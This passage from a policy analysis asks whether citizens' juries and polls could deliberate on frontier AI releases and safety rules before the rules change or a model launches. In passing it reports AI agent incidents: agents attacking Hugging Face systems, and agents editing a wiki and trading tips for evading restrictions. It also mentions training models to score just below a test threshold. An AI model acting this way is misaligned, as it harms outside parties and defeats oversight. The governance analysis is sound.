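GovAI mainly wanted to find out how often companies delay or withhold models in Europe. They delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on an index of overall ability. The EU had to wait once, when Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus there 71 days after its American launch, although European developers could build on the model from the first day.

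Of the 68 delays and non-releases in the data, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a lack of computing capacity or poor support for a language. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than text-only models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but the Act's rules on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the eight years covered, and regulators could not yet enforce them.

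Companies have postponed releases when they expected legal trouble, and Anthropic's 71-day delay in Europe would have been long enough for an online deliberative poll. A similar delay worldwide would cost a company much more, because one that holds a model back only in Europe can still earn money from it in the United States and keep up with its competitors there.

Regional delays have also become rarer. GovAI found no case from the first five months of 2026 in which a company delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater obstacle to European access than European regulation is.

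### Whether a release can be undone

A developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after launch and restored it 19 days later. Developers also routinely retire old models. Anthropic removed Claude Opus 4 from the model menu in its app on 16 January 2026, 34 weeks after releasing it. An ordinary citizens' jury that started on the release date would have reported after 27 weeks, when people could still choose the model in the app.

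Withdrawing a model becomes harder as customers rely on it more. A hospital that has built software around the model may need weeks to test a replacement, so withdrawing the model suddenly could also cause harm. A developer can reduce this risk by announcing in advance that access is provisional, or by tightening safeguards instead of removing the model.

Withdrawing a model also can't undo what people have already done with it. A jury that reports after release can deal well with a harm that builds up slowly, such as bad financial advice, but it would be too late to prevent a single catastrophic misuse. For the most dangerous abilities, the period before general release matters much more than being able to withdraw the model later.

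A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so any deliberation about whether to release it has to happen before publication. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals.

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could make time for deliberation by first offering the model through its own servers. If it did this for 17 weeks, a quick jury could study how people used the model before advising on whether to publish the weights. The delay would hurt researchers who need the weights to study the model, and users who want to run it without sending their data to the developer. Both groups would have good reason to ask for a shorter first stage, at least for models that pose little danger.

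CEPS (2026), a European think tank, argues that a developer who holds back a closed model gains time only until openly available models catch up. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the success rate of AI agents rose from 5% to 96% in about two years, excluding Mythos. If an open-weight model soon matches the one a jury is discussing, the jury can still influence how the developer behaves, but it can no longer keep the ability from becoming publicly available.

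### An ordinary release and a staged one

Opus 4.6 illustrates an ordinary release. Anthropic announced it on the day it became available, so the public window was close to zero. The length of the full window is unknown, but it was about ten weeks if the company began to consider the release only after launching Opus 4.5. In the staged case, the decision was whether to offer everyone a model as strong as Mythos Preview. The full window ran for at least 15 weeks, from the start of internal use on 24 February to the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June. The public window covered the last nine of those weeks. Where a format doesn't fit, the table lists the obstacle.

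| Format | Process time | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online deliberative poll, standing panel | 5 weeks | Secrecy | Within reach |
| Online deliberative poll, new participants | 7 to 10 weeks | Secrecy | Within reach if ready in 9 weeks |
| Online citizens' jury | 12 weeks | Speed | Secrecy |
| Quick jury | 17 weeks | Speed | Speed |
| Ordinary jury | 27 weeks | Speed | Speed |

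Both full windows are probably underestimates, because companies plan new models before they finish the previous ones. If the staged window were two weeks longer, secrecy would become the obstacle for a quick jury too. Older releases may have left more time. OpenAI began recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model in March 2023, which would have been enough time for an ordinary jury if the company had told the public.

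Even the online polls would have been risky for organisers in the staged case, because Anthropic had tied the general release to the quality of its safeguards rather than to a date. In April, nobody outside the company could have known that the release was nine weeks away. A developer can remove this uncertainty by promising not to make a model generally available before a set date. If Anthropic had promised to wait until 4 August, a quick jury that started on 7 April could have reported in time. But Anthropic would then have released Fable 5 eight weeks later than it did, and almost four weeks after the government cleared OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone.

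## Deliberating over standing rules instead of single decisions

Most citizens' juries cannot keep up with a company that releases a new model every two months. But a developer applies standing rules, such as its safety framework, to each release. If citizens deliberate over one of these rules instead of a single release, they only have to finish while the rule is still in force.

### One deliberation for many releases

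Suppose that a deliberation takes nine months, the resulting rule lasts two years, and the company releases a model every two months. If the panel had to advise on one release, four more models would have come out before it reported. If it writes a rule instead, the same work covers 12 releases:

releases governed = life of the rule ÷ interval between releases = 24 ÷ 2 = 12

That is about three weeks of deliberation per release. To avoid a gap, the organisers would have to start work on the next rule in month 15 of the current one. The same arrangement works for any process shorter than the life of the rule, so even a 59-week assembly could keep a two-year rule up to date.

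The company would still release four models during the first deliberation under whatever rule it already had. By the time the new rule expired, the evidence from the panel's first meetings would be more than two years old, and the company would have released over a dozen models since.

This arithmetic holds only if the rule lasts. If the company rewrote it after six months, nine months of deliberation would have produced a rule that covered only three releases. If the company rewrote the rule every six months, each nine-month panel would report on a version the company had already replaced.

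### Rules that citizens could discuss

Safety frameworks began as sets of conditional commitments of the form "if this is observed, we will do that". METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Anthropic chose this form because it expected new risks to appear quickly and could not describe them all beforehand. It applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under such a commitment. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

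A conditional commitment suits deliberation because people can discuss it before anyone knows whether a model meets the condition and before the company has a finished product waiting to be released.

Other rules describe how a model should behave. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, which explains how the model should act and why. OpenAI's Model Spec is similar and also states whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict. Many of the questions in these documents, such as how far a model should help an adult do something risky, need little technical knowledge. Usage policies set out what customers may do with a model.

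Some rules have legal force. California's SB 53 makes large developers comply with the safety frameworks they publish, but lets the companies decide most of what goes in them. The EU's Code of Practice is more specific. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers for each serious risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

### How long the rules have lasted

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the best-documented history. The dates and changes below come from Anthropic's changelog, and the durations follow from the dates.

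| Version | In force from | Lasted | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | 56 weeks | First conditional commitments |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 24 weeks | Threshold for AI research added, tests less tightly prescribed |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 6 weeks | Threshold for AI research split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 41 weeks | Security standard covers fewer insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 5 weeks | Complete rewrite |
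| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 4 weeks | Threshold for AI research clarified |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 4 weeks | Company's oversight trust may request outside review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 6 weeks | Threshold for new weapons revised |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | – | Threshold for AI research revised again |

The eight replaced versions lasted 18 weeks on average, but five of them lasted six weeks or less. Only three lasted long enough for a quick, 17-week jury to finish.

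But counting every version is too strict, because many revisions changed only a few passages. The first edition lasted 56 weeks, and the second, including its two minor revisions, lasted 71. An ordinary jury could have finished comfortably within either period, and an assembly within the second.

Some provisions also change faster than others. Anthropic's threshold for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons had much the same wording in July 2026 as in May 2025, although it no longer covered nuclear and radiological weapons. Over roughly the same period, the company changed its threshold for automated AI research several times. A jury's 2025 advice on how cautious the company should be about weapons would still have been usable a year later, while advice on how to measure the acceleration of research would have been usable for only a few months.

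Other companies' rules have lasted for similar periods. OpenAI's first safety framework lasted 16 months, from December 2023 to April 2025. Google DeepMind's first lasted about nine months and its second about eight. Anthropic's constitution, which covers model behaviour, was published in May 2023 and remained the public version for 32 months, until January 2026. OpenAI published its own document on behaviour, the Model Spec, in May 2024 and revised it five times in 2025.

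A two-year rule would therefore outlast most of these documents. If the rule lasted one year, which is closer to what companies have managed, it would cover six releases, and the organisers would have to begin the next nine-month process only three months after it took effect.

### Revisions that weakened a commitment

Some revisions changed how much a rule required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. That commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says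 are not hard commitments.

Anthropic's main reason is that a careful developer cannot make the world safe by stopping on its own. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one might lose its ability to do useful safety research. Some of the stronger safeguards may also be impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic cites a RAND report's assessment that the highest level of protection against theft is currently unachievable. The company could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

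The argument is plausible, but it would apply to almost any burdensome promise in a competitive industry. The company also loosened the commitment before reaching the levels at which it would be most burdensome. Whether to accept more risk to keep a careful developer at the front is a question of values that a citizens' jury could have discussed without technical training. An ordinary jury would have needed to start in August 2025 to report before the rewrite.

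Some revisions weakened Anthropic's policy, but others strengthened it. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose when it removes information from the public version of a report.

Outsiders have little chance to influence a revision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may have no time to respond beforehand. SB 53 requires companies to review their frameworks yearly and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days after making it.

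Rules for customers sometimes come with more notice. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company revises that policy each year in response to new abilities and customers' feedback. It published the latest version on 8 October 2026, five weeks before the changes took effect. A standing panel could barely have completed an online deliberative poll in that time, and the text was already final.

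A company can also announce a rule before writing it. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic said it planned to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That left almost 13 weeks, enough for an online citizens' jury if somebody had started organising it at once. Few frontier developers have given the public so much time before a decision. Anthropic already reports progress on such dated goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it met a target it had set itself for January 2027, to develop a better way of attacking its own safeguards.

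### Where outsiders helped write the rules

The European Commission involved far more people in drafting its Code of Practice than companies usually involve in drafting their own frameworks. Nearly 1,000 participants, including model developers, smaller firms, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March 2025, took comments on each, and finished on 10 July.

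The drafting took 40 weeks, about as long as the process in the example. It ended ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act and only three weeks before companies' duties began. Anthropic put three versions of its own policy into effect while the experts were writing. Despite the length of the process, participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft.

The text changed considerably between drafts. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that companies had to assess. The third made assessing it optional, despite protests from civil society groups and members of the European Parliament. The final Code requires companies to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. So many people commented at once that outsiders cannot easily tell whose comments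 led to a particular change.

This was a consultation, not a deliberation among citizens. Many participants represented organisations, and the large developers also had separate workshops with the experts. A random sample of Europeans might have cared more about discrimination, or might have agreed that the Code should focus on catastrophes.

In 2025, OpenAI had more than 1,000 people from different countries rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their preferences with what its Model Spec prescribed. In August it reported that the participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they did not, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. This gave the public a traceable influence on particular passages, which the Code's drafting rarely did. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements mattered. The participants also answered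 individually, like the people who voted on Anthropic's public constitution in 2023.

OpenAI issued a revised Model Spec in September and two more versions before the end of the year. Passages that reflected the public's views could remain through these revisions, but the company had no obligation to ask the public again before removing them.

### Limits set beforehand and review afterwards

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that citizens do the slower work, which suits their process, and leave urgent decisions to specialists. Before a crisis, an assembly would say what society values and how much risk it will accept, and set limits on what officials may do in an emergency. Specialists would then diagnose the problem and respond within those limits. Afterwards, an assembly would review whether they had acted legitimately.

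Anthropic's recent decision to delay a model shows how this could work. On 30 November 2026, the company said it was holding back its latest model for six weeks and limiting how staff could use it, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its software for detecting misuse was not yet good enough for such a capable model. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

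No jury could have made that decision in time, but an assembly could have set rules in advance for when a company must hold a model back, how soon it must tell the public, and what evidence it needs before ending the delay. The company would still have assessed the software itself. A quick jury that started work on the day of the announcement would report on 29 March 2027, about 11 weeks after the planned end of the delay. It could then examine whether the safeguards had improved or the company had just not wanted to wait any longer.

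Companies could ignore the findings of such a review unless they had agreed beforehand to act on them. The jurors would also need records of what the company knew at the time. They could not reconstruct these months later, so the rule would have to specify which records the company must keep and who may see them.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

The most ambitious proposal for a standing rule is in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on 12 September for companies to slow the rate at which their models become more capable. He gave two reasons. AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress much faster since about the summer, and in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a large group of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

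He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access like that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators may publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

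Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well, and that it would also give society more time for public deliberation. One year would be enough for an ordinary jury, but an average assembly takes seven weeks longer than that. Two years would be enough for either. The three steps give roles to evaluators, companies and governments, so someone else would have to organise the deliberation.

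In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and pacing of the frontier. CyberScoop reports that he is open to limits on the compute used for research but prefers to stop training and deployment until the matching safeguards exist, because this rewards companies for developing them. This is in effect a conditional commitment with legal force. According to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also wants states to be free to go further than the federal law in most areas.

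Anthropic is also trying out a two-week wait before it uses a frontier model to train future ones. Two weeks may be enough for engineers to run more tests, but no form of public deliberation is that quick. Citizens could influence such a wait only by helping to decide beforehand how long it should be and what must happen during it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would suit the leader. This is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the speed, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but considers even Anthropic's own safety standard badly inadequate, so he doubts the value of encouraging other companies to match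 it.

### A citizens' assembly as a witness

Within hours of the September essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei. Landemore and Audrey Tang argue that agreement among the companies will not end the race, because the companies and the governments in Washington and Beijing each fear that the others will carry on.

They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory problem that goes back to Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only if he doubts the others. Here the stag is a slowdown that makes AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead a company or country gains by racing.

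Some invented numbers show how much confidence this takes. Let a shared slowdown be worth 4 to a company, racing 3, and slowing down while somebody else races 0. If p is the probability that all the others hold back, slowing down is the better choice when

4p > 3, or p > 75%

If the company has four rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The company should then race, even though everyone would prefer the slowdown. If its confidence in each rival rose to 95%, the chance would be 81%, and the company should slow down. Small improvements in trust can therefore change the outcome without a world authority to force compliance.

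Landemore and Tang think this trust requires verification and a witness all parties believe. Embedded evaluators can provide some of the verification. But the companies engage them and set the thresholds they apply, so a rival company, let alone a rival government, has little reason to rely on their word. For the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly that is representative of humanity and independent of companies and governments.

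The proposal depends on the players being in a stag hunt. A government that thinks the danger is small may value a lead more than a shared slowdown. It would then race even if it were certain that everyone else would hold back, so a witness would not change its decision. The assembly might still persuade it that the danger was larger, but this is harder than reassuring a government that already wants to cooperate.

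An assembly would also contribute more independence than expertise. Its members could not inspect a training run, so they would depend on evaluators for the facts. They could judge only whether the evaluators had enough access and whether the limits were acceptable. Governments would have to let the organisers recruit people at random and let the members speak freely, and China's government in particular might refuse.

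Time is another difficulty. In her August essay, Landemore expected the stages leading to a global assembly to take several years, far longer than the six to twelve months that Amodei worries about. Such an assembly could help maintain a slowdown that had already begun, but would probably come too late to start one. Some preparation is under way. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, published practical recommendations in July 2026 for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

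### Unforeseen abilities and vague wording

The people who write a standing rule have to imagine models that do not exist yet. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. Anthropic left the policy's higher safety levels largely undefined because it did not know what they would require. A panel that met in 2024 would probably not have written a rule about large groups of agents that sacrifice some of their members so that the rest can succeed, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

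A rule lasts longer if it refers to harm instead of technology. "No system may break into other people's computers without permission" covers a single agent, a thousand agents, and kinds of system that don't exist yet. But a more general rule needs more interpretation. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether this one forbids a harmless test on a partner's network, or whether a company is in breach if it had good safeguards and they failed.

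Anthropic ran into this problem with its own policy when it found detailed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid. It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, and admits that people may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about what the policy means. If citizens approved such a rule, they might believe they had settled how much risk was acceptable when they had mostly left that decision to the officer.

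Further evidence can arrive too late to be useful. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help with biological weapons, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end. A rule therefore has to specify what happens while the answer is unknown. Anthropic has so far applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. A jury could make that practice mandatory, or decide that it was too burdensome for some kinds of risk. Either decision would settle in advance the cases in which the officer has the most discretion.

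### Expiry dates, review and reconvening

An expiry date prevents an old rule from governing models that its drafters did not foresee. The rule also needs a default in case nobody has agreed on a replacement by that date. If it simply lapsed, a company that disliked it could stall until the date passed, whereas keeping the old safeguards in force would give the company a reason to help finish the new version on time.

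A company could agree to leave the rule unchanged until it expired, except to make it stricter. This would address the problem that companies can rewrite the rules that bind them. It would not remove the pressure from competitors that led Anthropic to loosen its policy, and the board could break a promise it had made voluntarily. Even SB 53 requires a company only to follow its published framework, which the company can rewrite. A stronger law could require the company and its competitors to get the consent of a regulator or a citizens' panel before weakening their rules.

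Scheduled reviews deal with smaller problems. In the two-year example, the panel could meet after 12 months to review the decisions made so far under the rule. If the company had classed every doubtful case as harmless, the members could tighten the wording for the remaining six releases. They would also know which terms had caused trouble by the time work on the next rule began in month 15.

Some events cannot wait for a scheduled review. The rule could list triggers for recalling the panel early, such as an AI system attacking outside computers or a new ability the rule does not mention. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that randomly selected panels can reconvene very quickly. By the earlier estimates for standing panels, members already recruited and trained would need about five weeks for an online deliberative poll and ten for a jury. With a release every two months, the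 poll would fit between two releases, while the jury would delay one model by at least a week. Anthropic's six-week delay in November suggests that a company can occasionally bear an interruption of this length.

The triggers would have to be rare enough that the panel doesn't go back to deciding single releases, but not so rare that it meets only after a catastrophe. The company should not be the only one able to activate a trigger, since it would have to admit a problem and delay its own product. Embedded evaluators would be better placed to do it, because they see what happens inside the company and do not profit from the release. A regulator or a fixed number of panel members could have the same right, in case the evaluators missed something or hesitated to offend the company that gives them access.

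## Whether speed or secrecy is the main obstacle

A standing panel that needs five weeks to report is little use if it first hears of a decision on the day the decision takes effect. Earlier disclosure would help only if the company had been considering the choice for at least five weeks by then. Disclosure can give the public at most as much time as the company had, so its value depends on how long insiders knew about the decision before outsiders did.

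### GPT-4 and o1

Some of OpenAI's older models were known only to insiders for a long time. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck's post *How useful is the information you get* on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. This fits what is known about the model's outside testing and internal use. The obstacle was therefore secrecy rather than speed, because roughly 30 weeks would have been enough for an ordinary citizens' jury if OpenAI had announced the model's existence when pretraining ended.

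The case of o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, is less clear. Buck writes that OpenAI kept it secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to the release in September 2024. But Q* was a research project, and OpenAI may not have considered releasing a model for much of that time. The company had worked on the method for at least ten months by the release, but it probably spent less time than that deciding about the product. A jury that met in late 2023 could have discussed whether to pursue the method but would have had no product to examine.

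### How competition shortened the gaps

Buck thinks these gaps have since shrunk because a company with close competitors would lose too much by holding back a leading model for long. The few known periods of internal use also suggest the gaps have shrunk, though the figures for models after GPT-4 are only minimums.

He also estimates that working inside a frontier developer would now be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the company staff he asked gave similar answers. This is a guess about useful information in general, not about the dates of decisions. He hears a lot of industry gossip, so most people are probably further behind. If the estimate is roughly right, complete openness would give the public about 11 weeks, enough for an online deliberative poll but a week too short for an online jury and six weeks too short for a quick in-person one.

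Competition has therefore reduced secrecy without making deliberation easier. An announcement would have let a jury finish before the release of GPT-4, but not before that of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, if Anthropic took about ten weeks to consider that release. The gaps could widen again if one company got so far ahead that it no longer feared its rivals, as Buck also warns.

Two decisions in June 2026 left even less time for deliberation. The US government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and the public found out on 25 June, the day before the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the news to a report in The Information about a staff memo from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. If officials began considering the request when the president signed his order on AI security on 2 June, the full window was about three weeks,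 too short for any deliberative format.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the export-control directive on its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by the American non-profit Protect Democracy. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Even if the government had announced its concerns on the first day of sales, no public process could have finished within those three days.

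### The unpublished American framework

The executive order of June 2026 gave officials 60 days to write the framework for the government's voluntary 30-day reviews of new models. On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete but would not reveal its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said the government would not "broadcast" documents just because they were unclassified. The order classifies the test of hacking ability and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework itself.

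Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials also showed the framework to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies on 4 August. But Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the text.

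Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it does not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, during which the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. The framework excludes open models, so it doesn't cover the one kind of release that a developer cannot undo.

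Critics call this de facto licensing because the government has already shown it can stop a release. The left-leaning Center for American Progress warns that, under secret rules, an administration could give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. In *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, Semafor quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calling the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

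Developers can legally refuse a review, but one that hasn't seen the terms can't tell what it would be agreeing to. The public rules also give one official a lot of power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It suggests letting federally funded research centres check these assessments and having a standards agency publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

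The government had still not released the framework by early November. Protect Democracy requested it on 7 August and sued on 1 September. By mid-September officials had handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). On 30 October they refused to release any of 30 further records. One was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). The officials cited several legal grounds, including the exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

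The refusal came twelve weeks after the request, which is as long as an online citizens' jury takes. Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five models in that time. Protect Democracy had warned the court that information about the framework could go out of date within weeks, because the government applies the framework again to each new model.

Speed was also an obstacle while officials were writing the framework. The public knew from 2 June that it was coming, which left less than nine weeks before the deadline. An online poll could have covered general principles in that time, such as who should get early access, but a jury could not have finished. Since August, the only obstacle has been secrecy. Officials can amend the framework whenever they like, so a jury's findings could still be used, and if they had published it on 1 August, a quick jury could have reviewed it by 28 November.

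A jury might also have less evidence than before. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests frontier models, had been told to stop publishing its findings.

### How much secrecy is justified

Developers and governments give several reasons for secrecy, including competition, security and the danger of publishing hazardous details. But a citizens' jury needs to know only that a model exists, roughly what it can do and when the company plans to release it.

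Competition is a weak reason to hide a model's existence, because rivals often know already. Buck says some AI companies are good at tracking rumours about each other, and that he often gets good gossip about one company from friends at another. Hiding a model may therefore keep more information from the public than from competitors.

Hiding a model's abilities is easier to justify. If OpenAI had announced in 2023 that long reasoning made models much better at some tasks, every rival would have known what to try. A company can avoid revealing much of this by describing results instead of methods, though rivals can still infer from a surprising result that something new has worked.

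The planned release date is probably the most valuable of the three facts to a competitor, who could hurry to launch first. The company could instead promise not to release the model before a certain date, so that a jury would know how much time it had without learning the launch plan. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay on 30 November, it disclosed that the model existed, why it was worried and roughly how long it would wait. It evidently considered these disclosures acceptable, at least once it had decided to wait anyway.

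Security justifies hiding how a company stores and monitors its models. Knowing that a model exists doesn't help anyone steal it, though it may give thieves a reason to try. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, draws a similar distinction for the American framework. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, he says there may be good reasons to classify the test but none to hide how the programme works. A developer that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold. Knowing who makes the decision or what the trusted partners have to do wouldn't help it cheat in this way.

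Defenders of the secrecy also say that the framework will keep changing. That is a poor reason to withhold it, since the government could publish each version with a date, as Anthropic does with its safety policy.

Hazardous details, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, should stay secret. Jurors can still discuss how cautious a company should be with a model that might help make a biological weapon, even if they don't know which steps it helps with. Even a serious incident can be described publicly in some detail. About six weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, OpenAI published a 37-page report explaining why its safeguards had failed. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research published an independent account based on about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack, according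 to Protect Democracy's submission to the court.

### Outside evaluators and whistleblowers

In September, Anthropic promised to permanently embed independent evaluators. They will have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and may learn about a new model as early as staff do, but the public gains time to respond only if the evaluators disclose the model before the company acts. Nolan describes their job as verifying safety practices and reporting incidents, which doesn't oblige them to announce new models.

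Evaluators are more likely to improve the reliability of public information than to make it available earlier. Even their right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control may have limits. METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report came out almost two months after the pledge, with much of its most informative evidence redacted. Evaluators could give the public more time if they had to announce when a model more capable than any released one entered internal use. For Mythos Preview, this would have added at least six weeks before the April announcement.

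Whistleblower protection helps mainly when a company is hiding a danger or breaking the law. A planned release usually involves neither, so an employee who revealed the date might have no protection, even in California, which protects some staff who report catastrophic risks. Leaks also come at unpredictable times, and the one about GPT-5.6 gave the public one day's notice.

Some disclosures do not identify a pending decision. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that the company and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Several current employees supported him. The warning showed how worried some staff were and might persuade people that a citizens' assembly was needed, but they could not learn from it which decision was coming or when.

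Protecting employees who report incidents could be more useful for reviewing past decisions. Nolan reports that OpenAI kept quiet about an earlier incident in which its agents hijacked a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and exchanged tips for evading restrictions. Outside researchers discovered it later. An employee who felt safe reporting it could have given a review panel this evidence sooner.

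### Confidential citizens' juries

Citizens could also deliberate in secret, as American grand juries do. In the federal system, 16 to 23 citizens hear evidence behind closed doors for up to 18 months and decide whether to charge someone with a crime. A company or regulator could swear in a citizens' panel and brief it as soon as the company began to consider a release. The public window would stay the same length, but the panel could use the full window, which was about 30 weeks for GPT-4.

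The risk of a leak grows with the number of participants. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of n members does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each participant independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 29% for an average citizens' jury of 34 people and 90% for an average deliberative poll of 226. The 1% is invented, but the comparison shows a problem for fast formats. An online deliberative poll can fit into a ten-week release cycle, but it needs a large sample, which makes it hard to keep secret. A jury is easier to keep secret but needs at least 12 weeks, even online. A panel of 12 would reduce the chance of a leak to 11% but would be too small to represent a country well.

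Jurors could also profit by trading on what they learned. Protect Democracy noted in September that two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Members of a confidential jury would have to agree not to trade those shares, and perhaps shares in the companies' competitors and suppliers.

The main drawback of a secret jury is that nobody outside can check its work. Critics could not object to a one-sided briefing, and groups affected by the decision could not address the jurors. The company could claim public support for a decision the public had never heard of. An independent body could reduce this danger by choosing the jurors and speakers, and by publishing, without the hazardous details, the briefing and the jurors' reasons on release day. People could then see whether the process had been fair, but too late to influence that release.

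### Which obstacle matters for which decision

The full windows below come from the cases already described, and most are estimates. The third column shows how much disclosure at the start would have lengthened the public window. The last two columns show the obstacle for an online deliberative poll with new participants (7 to 10 weeks) and a quick jury (17 weeks).

| Decision | Full window | Time disclosure would add | Online poll | Quick jury |
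|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site of Meta's Hyperion data centre | 45 weeks | 41 weeks | Secrecy | Secrecy |
| Release of GPT-4 | about 30 weeks | about 30 weeks | Secrecy | Secrecy |
| General release after Mythos Preview | at least 15 weeks | at least 6 weeks | Within reach if ready in 9 weeks | Speed |
| Release of Opus 4.6 | about 10 weeks | about 10 weeks | Secrecy | Speed |
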